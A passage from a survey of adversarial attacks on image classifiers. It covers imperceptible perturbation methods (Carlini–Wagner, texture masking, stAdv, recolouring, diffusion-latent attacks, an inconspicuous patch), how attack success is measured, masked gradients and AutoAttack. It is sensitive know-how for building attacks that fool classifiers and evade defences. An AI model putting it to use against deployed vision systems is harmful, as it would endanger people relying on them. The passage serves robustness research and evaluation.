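Borji argues that requiring attacks to be invisible is a mistake. A self-driving car should read a traffic sign correctly whether or not a passer-by could see that someone had altered it. Borji rejects the objection that people would notice and report visible alterations, because nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale, and an attacker can wait until no one is looking. A face-verification system, for example, handles millions of pictures so that people don't have to check them. Borji adds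 that errors from visible changes matter just as much as errors from invisible ones and may be more common, and that the small bound on changes has kept researchers working on kinds of network that may never become robust.

He proposes a definition without any limit on size. With $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the true label, as an expert would give it, $x'$ is an adversarial version of a correctly classified image $x$ if

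$$g(x') = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq g(x).$$

This covers rotation, scaling and blur as well as noise. Researchers would then plot accuracy against the strength of the change instead of reporting accuracy at one bound.

The definition drops indistinguishability and inconspicuousness but still requires the label to stay the same, so applying it requires knowing $g(x')$. People can supply this label for a few hundred test images, but not for the new images that adversarial training creates at every step. A small bound helps because a perturbation too small to see cannot have changed the label, so the program can reuse the old one.

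*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) judges norms by this standard, asking which are better for "propagating labels" from an image to its neighbours. Its example uses MNIST digits but leaves out the 1s, because many look like 7s. The closest pair from different classes under ℓ0 was a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. Under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, a digit can be closer to a digit from another class than to a noisy copy of itself. The ℓ∞ norm avoids this error because two different digits nearly always differ by almost the full range from black to white in at least one pixel. Goodfellow adds that the example suits ℓ∞ and that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on others.

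This reply justifies a rule that keeps labels fixed, but such a rule can allow visible changes. Anyone can see that a photograph of a dog has been turned by ten degrees, and it is still a photograph of a dog. A norm bound also does not keep labels fixed at every size. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, Sharif and colleagues' participants mislabelled nearly two thirds of the pictures built to mislead them. Borji's objection and the reply to it therefore leave open the practical question of how large a change, and of what kind, a training program can make before the old label is no longer safe to reuse.

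## How attacks are built to escape notice

An attacker wants an altered image to fool the classifier without making a person suspicious. A program can tell from the classifier's output whether the image fools it, but to estimate whether a person would notice the change, it needs a substitute for the viewer, such as a norm, a colour formula or a model that generates pictures. The families of attack differ mainly in which substitute they use, and so in which weakness of human vision they exploit. Some of the inventors tested their images on people, but few of them used images that fool a robust model.

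### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and searches for the largest loss. Smallest-norm attacks instead fix the error they want and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it. The difficulty is that a classifier's decision jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues got around this by adding a smooth penalty to the size of the change, and in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner improved the penalty. For a target class $t$, their attack minimises

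$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$ before softmax. The penalty $f$ is the number of points by which the target class trails the leader, and it is zero once the target class leads. According to Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Carlini and Wagner compared several penalties and found this one the most efficient.

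The constant $c$ sets the weight of the error relative to the perturbation's size. Suppose the target class trails by 2 points, and each unit of perturbation in the best direction closes the gap by 4. The attack then minimizes $s^2 + c\cdot\max(2-4s, 0)$, where $s$ is the size of the perturbation. With $c = 0.1$, the minimum is at $s = 0.2$, where the target still trails by 1.2 points, so the attack fails. For any $c$ of at least 0.25, the minimum is at $s = 0.5$, where the gap just closes. With cross-entropy, extra confidence would keep reducing the loss beyond that point, so a large $c$ would produce a larger perturbation than necessary. Real networks are not linear, so the attack tries a range of values for $c$ and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

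This method relies only on people finding small differences hard to see, and ignores where in the picture those differences fall. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks of this kind as hard to see only "accidentally". Carlini and Wagner used norms to measure visibility. They set out to break defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's output probabilities and is not a form of adversarial training.

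### Hiding changes in busy texture

People notice a change less when the pixels around it already vary a lot, an effect called contrast masking. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* by changing ten pixels by the same amount in two places in a photograph. The changes are hard to find on a cluttered desk but easy to see on a plain black bag.

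Their attack measures the standard deviation of each pixel and its eight neighbours, and divides the change to that pixel by it:

$$D(x,x') = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{SD_i}.$$

A change of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale adds 5 to $D$ where the standard deviation is 0.01, as on a smooth wall, but only 0.25 where it is 0.2, as in foliage. The attack tries to make the target class's probability exceed that of every other class by as much as possible while keeping $D$ within a fixed limit. It ranks the pixels by how much changing them would raise this lead per unit added to $D$, changes the top 20 by 0.01, and repeats until $D$ reaches the limit.

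Luo and colleagues support their claim that the changes are hard to see with example pictures and scores on their own distance measure, but they did not test it with human viewers. Their CIFAR-10 images averaged 51.98 on that measure, and those of an older attack, JSMA, averaged 92.25. Their attack is designed to keep this distance low, so it naturally scores well. They attacked two standard eight-layer networks, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to the adversarial images, which had to keep working after compression or noise. After JPEG compression, 76% of them still fooled the network, compared with 52.3% of images made with an iterative version of FGSM.

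Göpfert and colleagues also hide changes in texture, but they measure it by entropy. They sort the grey values around each pixel into bins and compute

$$S = -\sum_p p \log p,$$

where each $p$ is the share of neighbouring pixels in one bin. The result is zero if all the neighbours have the same grey value, and it grows as the values spread out. Their attack takes repeated gradient steps towards a chosen wrong class, but only changes pixels whose entropy exceeds 4.2. If the logarithm is to base 2, that is the entropy of about 18 equally common grey levels. Sparing part of the picture has a price, because the remaining pixels must change more. In a demonstration with random masks, the attack needed 14 steps when the mask let through 43% of the full strength and 86 steps when it let through 4%.

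To test whether people could see the changes, Göpfert and colleagues attacked each of 80 ImageNet photographs twice, once with plain gradient steps and once with the entropy mask. Each attack ran until the network was 99% certain of the wrong class. The 35 participants saw each original paired with itself, with the plain attack and with the masked attack. They viewed each pair for five seconds and then answered "Identical" or "Different".

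Participants called the masked pairs identical more than half the time, far more often than the plain pairs but significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. Masking therefore makes an attack much harder to see, but not invisible. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the masked images "are not perceived as differing from their respective originals".

Göpfert and colleagues attacked a standard Inception v3 network and leave open how well their method would work against defences. They also observe that attackers must make larger changes to fool robust networks, and that these changes tend to be visible. The participants' answers therefore provide little evidence about images altered enough to fool a robust model.

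### Limits on colour distance and on frequency

Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson (2020) replaced the pixel norm in the Carlini–Wagner objective with the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000. This formula divides a difference in chroma by $1 + 0.045\,C$, where $C$ is the average chroma of the two colours. Near grey, where $C$ is close to zero, a chroma difference of 3 counts as about 3 and is visible side by side. In a vivid colour with a chroma of 60, the same difference counts as 0.8, just below the visibility threshold of about 1. The attack therefore concentrates its changes in strongly coloured areas.

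A frequency limit relies on people seeing coarse patterns better than very fine ones. Cheng Luo and co-workers (2022) split the picture into a coarse version and the remaining fine detail, and penalise changes to the coarse version. If an attacker raises two diagonal pixels of a 2×2 block by 8 and lowers the other two by 8, the block's average stays the same and the penalty is zero. If the attacker raises all four by 8, the average rises by 8 and the penalty applies. The perturbation ends up as fine speckle, which is easier to overlook from a distance than when someone zooms in.

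Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recommend nearly the opposite in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They find the high-frequency noise of ordinary pixel attacks easy to see, and add that defences which clean an image before classifying it can easily remove such noise. The two views are compatible because the noise is easy to overlook in texture but not on a smooth background, and a frequency limit does not control where the noise falls.

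### Moving pixels instead of changing their values

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduces stAdv, an attack that distorts the geometry of an image instead of changing its colours. It assigns each pixel of the new image a small displacement, which determines where in the original the pixel's value comes from. Together, these displacements are called the flow field. Because they are usually fractions of a pixel, the program blends the values of the four nearest original pixels, weighted by closeness.

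Suppose a pixel with the value 100 lies next to one with the value 180, and the flow points a quarter of the way from the first to the second. The new value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 180 = 120, a change of 20 steps, more than twice what an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows. The same displacement changes nothing in a uniform area. The attack therefore changes the image mostly along edges, and Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements there.

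With $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ for the horizontal and vertical displacement of a pixel, stAdv minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \tau \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

The attack moves pixels so as to minimise a loss with two terms. The first is the Carlini–Wagner penalty. The second grows when a pixel $p$ and its immediate neighbours $q$ move differently. It is zero when the whole picture shifts, because all the displacements are equal, and large when an edge is torn apart. The attack relies on people's tolerance for slight, smooth distortions of shape, which also occur naturally, for example in handwriting.

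Xiao and colleagues tested 600 attacked photographs on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw each original and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. In 2,740 judgements, 93 workers chose the altered image 47.01% of the time, with a stated uncertainty of 1.96 percentage points. The expected rate would be 50% if the images were indistinguishable.

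The result is close to chance but probably not equal to it. If the judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 0.95 points, which would put the result three standard errors below 50%. Workers would produce this result if they recognised the original in about 6% of trials and guessed in the rest. They were also asked which picture was more realistic, not which had been altered, and someone can notice a difference without finding either version less realistic. The study is good evidence that the warped images look natural at a glance, but weaker evidence that a careful viewer could not tell them from the originals.

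The photographs in the study fooled a standard Inception v3. Xiao and colleagues also tried stAdv on adversarially trained networks for digits and CIFAR-10, apparently with images made using undefended networks. The figures below are for PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Success against the smaller network (ResNet-32) | Success against the larger network (wide ResNet-34) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 22.8% | 14.9% |
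| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| stAdv | 49.2% | 31.6% |

Adversarial training against pixel changes evidently protects less well against warping. The comparison is uneven, though, because stAdv had no bound comparable to 8/255, and the other two attacks transfer poorly to robust networks. No viewers judged the CIFAR-10 images, so the human judgments and the results on robust networks come from different images.

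### Recolouring

People recognise most objects by their shape and accept many of them in almost any colour. Recolouring attacks exploit this by making changes far larger than the usual norm bounds allow. They aim to be inconspicuous, even if the image visibly differs from the original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing such attacks on people, describes three of them.

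SemanticAdv, published by Hosseini and Poovendran in 2018, is the simplest of these attacks. It converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, then shifts the hue and saturation. It leaves the value, which is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers, unchanged. A red pixel of (200, 40, 40) can thus become a green one of (40, 200, 40), a change of 160 steps in two channels with the value still at 200. Keeping the value fixed preserves outlines and shading. The method's weakness is that it changes colours regardless of what the picture shows, so it can produce a green face, which looks wrong, as well as a green car, which looks ordinary.

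cAdv (Bhattad and colleagues, 2020) lets a neural network choose colours that fit. The network is a colourisation model, which turns black-and-white pictures into colour ones with the help of hints about the colours at certain points. The attack takes hints from the original picture and alters them until the recoloured result fools the classifier. The grey picture remains fixed, and the colourisation model's sense of what looks natural limits the colours.

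Natural Color Fool (Yuan and colleagues, 2022) uses ADE20K, a dataset of scenes, to find the realistic range of colours for each type of region. It then divides the target picture into regions and recolours each one from the matching range, looking for a combination that causes an error. A colour that is realistic for a region on its own can still clash with the light in a particular photograph.

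Fazlija and colleagues report that cAdv's inventors used human raters and that the SemanticAdv paper includes no evaluation of image quality. Chen and colleagues report that Natural Color Fool transfers to both standard and defended networks. Fazlija and colleagues later ran all three attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and showed the resulting images to people.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

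A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can start with pure noise and clean it up step by step into a new image that looks like a photograph. Many such models work on a latent, a compressed description of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels. An attacker can alter the latent instead of the pixels and let the decoder produce a natural-looking image. The changed image need not be close to the original in any norm. The attack relies on viewers not knowing exactly which details the original contained.

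DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, uses the public model Stable Diffusion and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the denoising process backwards for a few steps, which turns the original picture into a slightly noisy latent. Denoising that latent would reproduce the picture almost exactly.
2. Alter the latent, denoise it, and classify the result.
3. Adjust the latent to lower a weighted sum of three losses, and repeat.

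The first of DiffAttack's three losses rewards errors by a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker can access and uses in place of the real target. The second is meant to make the diffusion model's cross-attention maps uniform. These maps record how strongly each part of the picture corresponds to a word in its caption, so in a uniform map the word "dog" is no longer linked to the dog. Chen and colleagues reason that images which confuse such a broadly trained model should also confuse unfamiliar classifiers. The third loss preserves the picture's structure by keeping the self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another, close to those of the original.

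The number of backward steps also limits the change. Early denoising steps settle the layout of a picture and late ones settle its details, so an attacker who goes back only a few steps can change the details but not the layout. Going back further lets the attacker change more, but it also distorts the picture more. Chen and colleagues, who invented DiffAttack, tested whether the attack transfers to other networks and to defences, including ones that clean the image first. According to Fazlija and colleagues, Chen's team judged the attack's images only by automated measures.

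ACA (Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues, 2023) also maps the picture into a diffusion model's latent space, then moves it along the manifold, the surface on which natural images lie. The exact gradient would require backpropagation through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation, so ACA approximates it with a shortcut called skip gradient. ACA limits how much the latent can change, but this puts no fixed limit on the change to the pixels. Chen and colleagues also relied on automated measures of quality.

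AdvPP, by Zhang and colleagues, draws images at random from a distribution that favours both error and resemblance:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; e^{-c f(x')} \cdot p_{\text{dis}}(x' \mid x).$$

The first factor is large when the classifier chooses the target class, and the second is large when $x'$ resembles the original $x$. If the second factor is a bell curve around the original, proportional to $e^{-\|x'-x\|_2^2}$, the negative logarithm of the product is $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c f(x')$ plus a constant, which is the smallest-norm objective again. An ℓ2 attack therefore measures resemblance only by distance in pixel space. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model. For digits, they train it on scaled, rotated and warped copies of a single digit. For photographs, they fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on the single photograph being attacked.

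The attack then runs the denoising process, shifting each step slightly. An ordinary step draws the next, less noisy image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. AdvPP estimates the finished image, computes the direction $g$ that would make the classifier more likely to predict the target class, and moves the mean to $\mu + \frac{c}{T}\Sigma g$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

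Robust classifiers were part of Zhang and colleagues' motivation. When they sampled images from the first factor alone, a standard digit classifier produced blurry shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clear digits of the target class. An attack that fools an adversarially trained classifier under an ℓ2 penalty tends to leave visible traces of the target digit. Zhang and colleagues hoped a better model of resemblance would avoid this. They attacked an adversarially trained network in their digit experiments. Fazlija and colleagues count them among the researchers who used human raters.

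Later work mostly tries to stop the generator from changing the image too much. *AdvDiff* (2023) adds the classifier's gradients during generation and warns that in generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, a small change to the latent can produce entirely different content. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes Diff-PGD, which runs a diffusion-based cleaning step inside the gradient loop so that the attack survives cleaning, and StealthDiffusion, which adds a module that keeps the output consistent with the original. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats resemblance to the original and attack success as conflicting goals that a single search must satisfy.

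*AdvAD* (2025) argues that generators are too unpredictable for imperceptible attacks, since some of their images show unnatural textures or altered content, especially when the picture is complex. It uses the mathematics of diffusion to describe a path from noise to the adversarial image, and designs the path so that the final perturbation is as weak as possible. Like the oldest methods, it aims for a small change to the pixels.

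### Patches that do not stand out

A patch attack changes only one region of an image but can change the pixels there by any amount. Early patches looked like bright stickers. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) try to make a patch that people overlook, using an 84×84-pixel square that covers 14% of a 224×224 photograph.

To choose which square of the image to change, their program computes one map of the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision and another of how easily people would notice a change at each point. The second map follows the idea of Luo and colleagues that variation hides changes, but it requires variation both horizontally and vertically, because people notice damage to a straight edge. The program picks the square with the highest total of importance divided by visibility. It then adjusts the square's original pixels to favour the target class, penalising each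 change according to its visibility.

The update rule also protects colour. The program averages the gradient over red, green and blue to get a single number $\bar g$, and multiplies all three values of a pixel by the same factor:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\text{Sens}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the current pixel value, $\eta$ the step size and Sens the visibility at that point. An orange pixel of (200, 100, 50) may thus become (180, 90, 45), a darker orange, but never green. The rule relies on people being less sensitive to changes in brightness than to changes of base colour. Dutta and Zhang concede that it ignores neighbouring pixels, so single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark.

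In a user study of IAP, 28 people viewed 20 pairs of clean and attacked images, half with IAP patches and half with PGD confined to the patch at ℓ∞ 16/255. Participants found the IAP patch in 4.2% of cases and the PGD patch in 94.5%. All had a background in machine learning, which should have made them better than average at this task. But they could answer that both images looked clean, so someone with only a faint suspicion did not have to pick one. Requiring a choice between the two images would have been a stricter test.

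With the patch added, standard networks classified over 99% of the ImageNet photographs as toasters. The patch also evaded six defences designed to find or remove patches, with success rates between 78.6% and 100%. Those defences look for regions that stand out, and this patch is designed not to stand out. Dutta and Zhang did not report an attack on an adversarially trained network.

### Which attacks have faced people and robust models

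The table compares the attacks by what they hold fixed and how their inventors tested them. It leaves out the limits on colour distance and frequency, which an attacker can add to most gradient methods.

| Family | What the attack keeps fixed or small | Test on people by the inventors | Robust model as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm: Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 size of the change | None; visibility measured by norms | No; defensive distillation |
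| Busy texture: Luo and colleagues | Changes in smooth areas | None | No |
| Busy texture: Göpfert and colleagues | All pixels in areas of low entropy | 35 participants, pairs shown for 5 seconds | No |
| Moving pixels: stAdv | Differences in movement between neighbouring pixels | 93 workers, 2,740 judgements | Yes, apparently by transfer only |
| Recolouring: SemanticAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool | Shapes and shading; in the last two, also plausible colours | Raters for cAdv; none for SemanticAdv | Transfer to defended networks for Natural Color Fool |
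| Diffusion latent: DiffAttack, ACA | Layout and structure, or distance in latent space | None; automated measures | Transfer to defences for DiffAttack |
| Diffusion sampling: AdvPP | Resemblance according to a model fitted to the image | Raters | Yes, for digits |
| Patch: IAP | Everything outside the patch; base colours within it | 28 people with a machine-learning background | No; six patch defences |

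## What attack success means and how methods are compared

Papers usually report an attack's success rate as a single percentage. Two papers can run the same attack on the same classifier and report different rates because they calculate the rate over different sets of images. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 600 correctly afterward. It now gets 400 images wrong, so the success rate over all images is 40%. But it had already gotten 200 images wrong before the attack. If those stay wrong, the attack caused errors on 200 of the 800 images the classifier originally got right, a success rate of 25%. Robust accuracy is 60% under both calculations.

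*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a test of gradient-based attacks, measures success as a share of all images. Success is then one minus robust accuracy, which in the example is 20% before the attacker changes any pixels. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every tested model classifies correctly, so both ways of counting give the same result. However, this leaves out the harder photographs, which are probably also the easiest to attack.

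The choice of denominator may even explain an entire finding. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on seven networks with medical images and counted every error after the attack as a success. When the ℓ∞ bound rose from 2/255 to 32/255, success against convolutional networks under direct attack stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. The paper concludes that success depends little on perturbation size. But the networks had weights learned from ImageNet photographs, with no further training on medical images. A network that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Errors of that kind would also keep the measured success rate nearly constant, so the result is weak evidence about attacks.

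What counts as an error also varies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class, of which ImageNet has 999 for each image, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the class the attacker chose. An untargeted success can therefore be a minor error, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which gives an idea of how much harder targeted attacks are.

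Finally, a success rate may describe one attack or the worst case over several. If attack A fools 200 of the 800 images and attack B fools 180, with 120 fooled by both, then together they fool 260, or 32.5%. The combined rate is the relevant one for a defender, because an attacker can try both attacks.

### Equal norm or equal visibility

Most comparisons give every attack the same norm bound, but some attacks use more of it than others. Within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, one attack may change nearly every value by 8/255 while another changes most of them by 2/255. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) warns that an attacker can improve transfer by making the perturbation longer in ℓ2 and easier to see, without exceeding the ℓ∞ bound. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already suggested a partial remedy, which is to move each attack's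 finished images to a common distance from the originals.

Comparisons also depend on the choice of distance. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), the largest change to a pixel was on average about 15 times as big for patches as for noise spread over the whole image, but the patches altered only 6% of the pixels and the noise altered almost all of them. Patches are therefore the larger perturbation under ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any pixel, but the smaller one under ℓ0, which counts altered pixels. Bounds in different norms are not interchangeable either. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 under three norms, each with its own bound. Measured by LPIPS, a learned image distance, the ℓ2 images were about an eighth as far from the originals as the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ images.

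Attacks built to transfer may succeed partly because they make visible changes. According to *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), Zhao and co-workers compared 23 transfer attacks at ℓ∞ 16/255 and found many of the strong ones easier to see than plain PGD. They advise that a single ℓ∞ bound is not enough for a fair comparison of how attacks look. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that ℓ∞ examples transferred better than ℓ1 and ℓ2 ones but often had lower SSIM. It proposed calling an attack stronger only if it causes more errors while keeping SSIM high.

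The alternative is to compare attacks that are equally visible to people. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw and colleagues measured visibility as the share of image pairs that people called "different". People called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", so an invisible change would score about 4%. The invented figures below use the same measure for two attacks.

| ℓ∞ bound | Attack A: success | Attack A: called "different" | Attack B: success | Attack B: called "different" |
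|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| 12/255 | 75% | 55% | 65% | 30% |

At equal norm, A succeeds more often than B in every row. But if people may notice at most 10% of the pairs, A is limited to 4/255 and succeeds 35% of the time, while B can go up to 8/255 and succeeds 45% of the time. If people may notice up to 30%, B succeeds 65% of the time and A 60%.

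The right ranking depends on the question. Attacks should be compared at equal norm to check whether a model is as robust as its designers claim within 8/255, because the claim is about the norm. To find out whether attacks that people overlook still succeed, researchers should compare them at equal visibility, which they have to test with people.

### One bound or the whole curve

A ranking can also change with the bound, so a success rate at 8/255 alone may mislead. Plotting success against perturbation size avoids this and helps expose broken experiments. A larger bound permits everything a smaller one does, so a working attack should succeed more often as the bound grows. With no bound, the attacker can replace the image and should nearly always succeed, so if the curve levels off well below 100%, the attack probably has a fault.

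Cinà and colleagues turn the curve into a single score, which they call optimality. It also solves a practical problem. Attacks with a fixed bound normally come with a success rate and smallest-norm attacks with a median distance, and nobody can compare the two directly. AttackBench scores both kinds as follows:

1. Run every attack on every image and record the smallest perturbation with which it fools the model.
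2. For each image, take the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Together these form an imaginary best attack, $a^*$.
3. For each attack, draw robust accuracy against the bound ε, up to the point $\varepsilon_0$ where the best attack has brought accuracy to zero, and measure the area under the curve. Call it $A$.
4. Compare that area with the area $A^*$ of the best attack:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

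where $\rho$ is clean accuracy. The product $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area under the curve of an attack that never works. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best on every image scores 1.

In an example with four correctly classified images, the best attack needs perturbations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 8, and the area $A^*$ is the average, 5. Another attack needs 3, 4 and 8 steps on the first, second and fourth images and fails on the third, which counts as 8. Its area is 5.75, and its optimality is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5), or 0.75. At a single bound of 4 steps, both attacks fool two of the four images, so their success rates at that bound would not show the difference.

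An attack's score depends on which other attacks it is compared with. If every attack misses an easy perturbation, then so does $a^*$, and all of them score better than they should. Cinà and colleagues reduce this risk by pooling 102 implementations of 20 attacks, in more than 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The final ranking averages each attack's optimality over several models, separately for each norm, and very few attacks outperform all their competitors. Since the score measures distance by a norm, it ranks attacks by how small their changes are, not by how hard those changes are to see.

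### Equal computation and equal tuning

Attacks succeed more often when they search longer, so they should get the same amount of computation. Counting steps doesn't ensure this, because some attacks need one forward and one backward pass per step, while others restart several times or search for good settings along the way. AttackBench therefore counts passes through the model and stops each attack at a set limit. It keeps the best image the attack found, which is not always the last one.

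One step of an attack can require much more computation than one step of another. Plain PGD computes one gradient per step. The momentum integrated gradient attack (MIG) averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input image, then adds the directions of earlier steps. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used 20 points on that path, so ten steps of MIG need as many gradients as 200 steps of PGD. In the paper's experiments, MIG took about seven times as long as PGD with 20 steps.

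MIG also illustrates why direct and transferred attacks need separate rankings. Awad and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained DenseNet121 directly at ℓ∞ 5/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 8.1% and MIG to 16.6%, so PGD was the stronger attack, although the two tests used different numbers of images. They still chose MIG for their transfer experiments because its perturbations carry over between different kinds of network, while PGD's mostly do not. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* notes that researchers have seldom checked whether attacks that are hard to see under direct access remain so when they have to transfer.

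Comparisons also depend on each attack's settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter κ, the lead that the wrong class must reach for the attack to count as successful. A larger lead requires a larger perturbation but may help the image fool other models. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) set κ to zero because the other attacks have no such option, and it acknowledges that its conclusions hold only for the chosen settings. *RobustBlack* (2024) mostly kept default values when it ran ten transfer attacks on strong defences at 4/255. Using defaults at least treats every attack alike. A comparison is suspect when inventors tune their own attack but leave the others at their default settings.

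The same attack with the same settings can perform differently in two software libraries. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the code they tested, some of which stopped attacks from running properly. One remedy is a shared code base, such as the collection of more than 30 transfer attacks in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023).

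### Masked gradients

A poor comparison between attacks misleads people about how well those attacks work. Testing a defence with a poor attack also makes the defence look more robust than it is, because every image the attack fails on counts as robust.

A defender can make a network appear robust to PGD by multiplying all its scores by 100. No prediction changes, because the highest score stays the highest. But where the correct class led by 3 points, it now leads by 300, and its probability is about $10^{-130}$ below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic this difference rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss and its sign are then also zero, so PGD's steps leave the image unchanged. The network's robust accuracy appears to be as high as its clean accuracy, although every perturbation that fooled the network before still does.

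This is a masked gradient, also called an obfuscated one. A defence can also mask gradients by rounding pixel values, so that small changes have no effect until they cross a rounding threshold, by adding randomness, or by passing the image through so many operations that the gradient vanishes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in 2018. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that they broke seven defences from a single conference. An attacker can often get around the masking by computing the gradient as if the rounding did nothing, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

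A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if transferred images fool a model more often than a direct white-box attack does, the direct attack is faulty. An attack that gets weaker with more steps is also faulty.

Masking can also arise unintentionally. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack to the loss on clean images. Talluri reports that Li and co-workers (2025) found that TRADES masks gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight.

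A thorough test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence and targets its weakest part. In 2020 Tramèr and co-workers used such attacks to defeat thirteen published defences, most of which had passed their inventors' own attempts at adaptive evaluation. But adaptive attacks take skill to design, and defences tested with different attacks are hard to rank against each other.

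### AutoAttack and what it misses

AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, gives up some of that thoroughness to make results easier to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built it in 2020 by combining four attacks that need no tuning and can each succeed where another fails.

| Part | How it searches | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with steps that shrink when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
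| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | Scores so large that cross-entropy has no gradient |
| FAB | Moves towards the nearest point where the predicted class changes | A loss that leads nowhere inside the bound |
| Square | Changes random square areas and keeps what helps, without gradients | Masked gradients |

The loss in the second part, the difference of logits ratio, is

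$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has 5 points and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same, so the defender's trick no longer works.

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

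A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence, so the leaderboard restricts entry to keep out models that only make gradient-based attacks ineffective. Stronger attacks than AutoAttack also exist for more ordinary defences. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and co-workers did better on 16 of 20 models. An AutoAttack score is therefore still an upper bound on robust accuracy, though a far tighter one than most earlier papers gave.

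Diffusion purification is a recent defence that looked much stronger than it was. It adds random noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model in the hope of removing the perturbation too, and classifies the result. An attacker has to compute a gradient through all the denoising steps, and the noise differs between runs. Talluri summarises a re-evaluation by Kassis and co-workers (2025), who traced the high scores to two mistakes in earlier tests, which had used incorrect gradients through the diffusion model and purified each attacked image only once.

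The second mistake matters because an attacker can submit the same image again. If purification restores the correct label in 90% of runs, a single trial gives 90% robust accuracy, but an attacker who tries ten times has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. The defender could purify the image many times and take a majority vote, which works as long as most runs give the correct label. Kassis and co-workers found that the defence collapsed even with the vote when the attack used correct gradients. Talluri adds that a second group confirmed the weakness with its own attack.

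### Multiplying success by similarity

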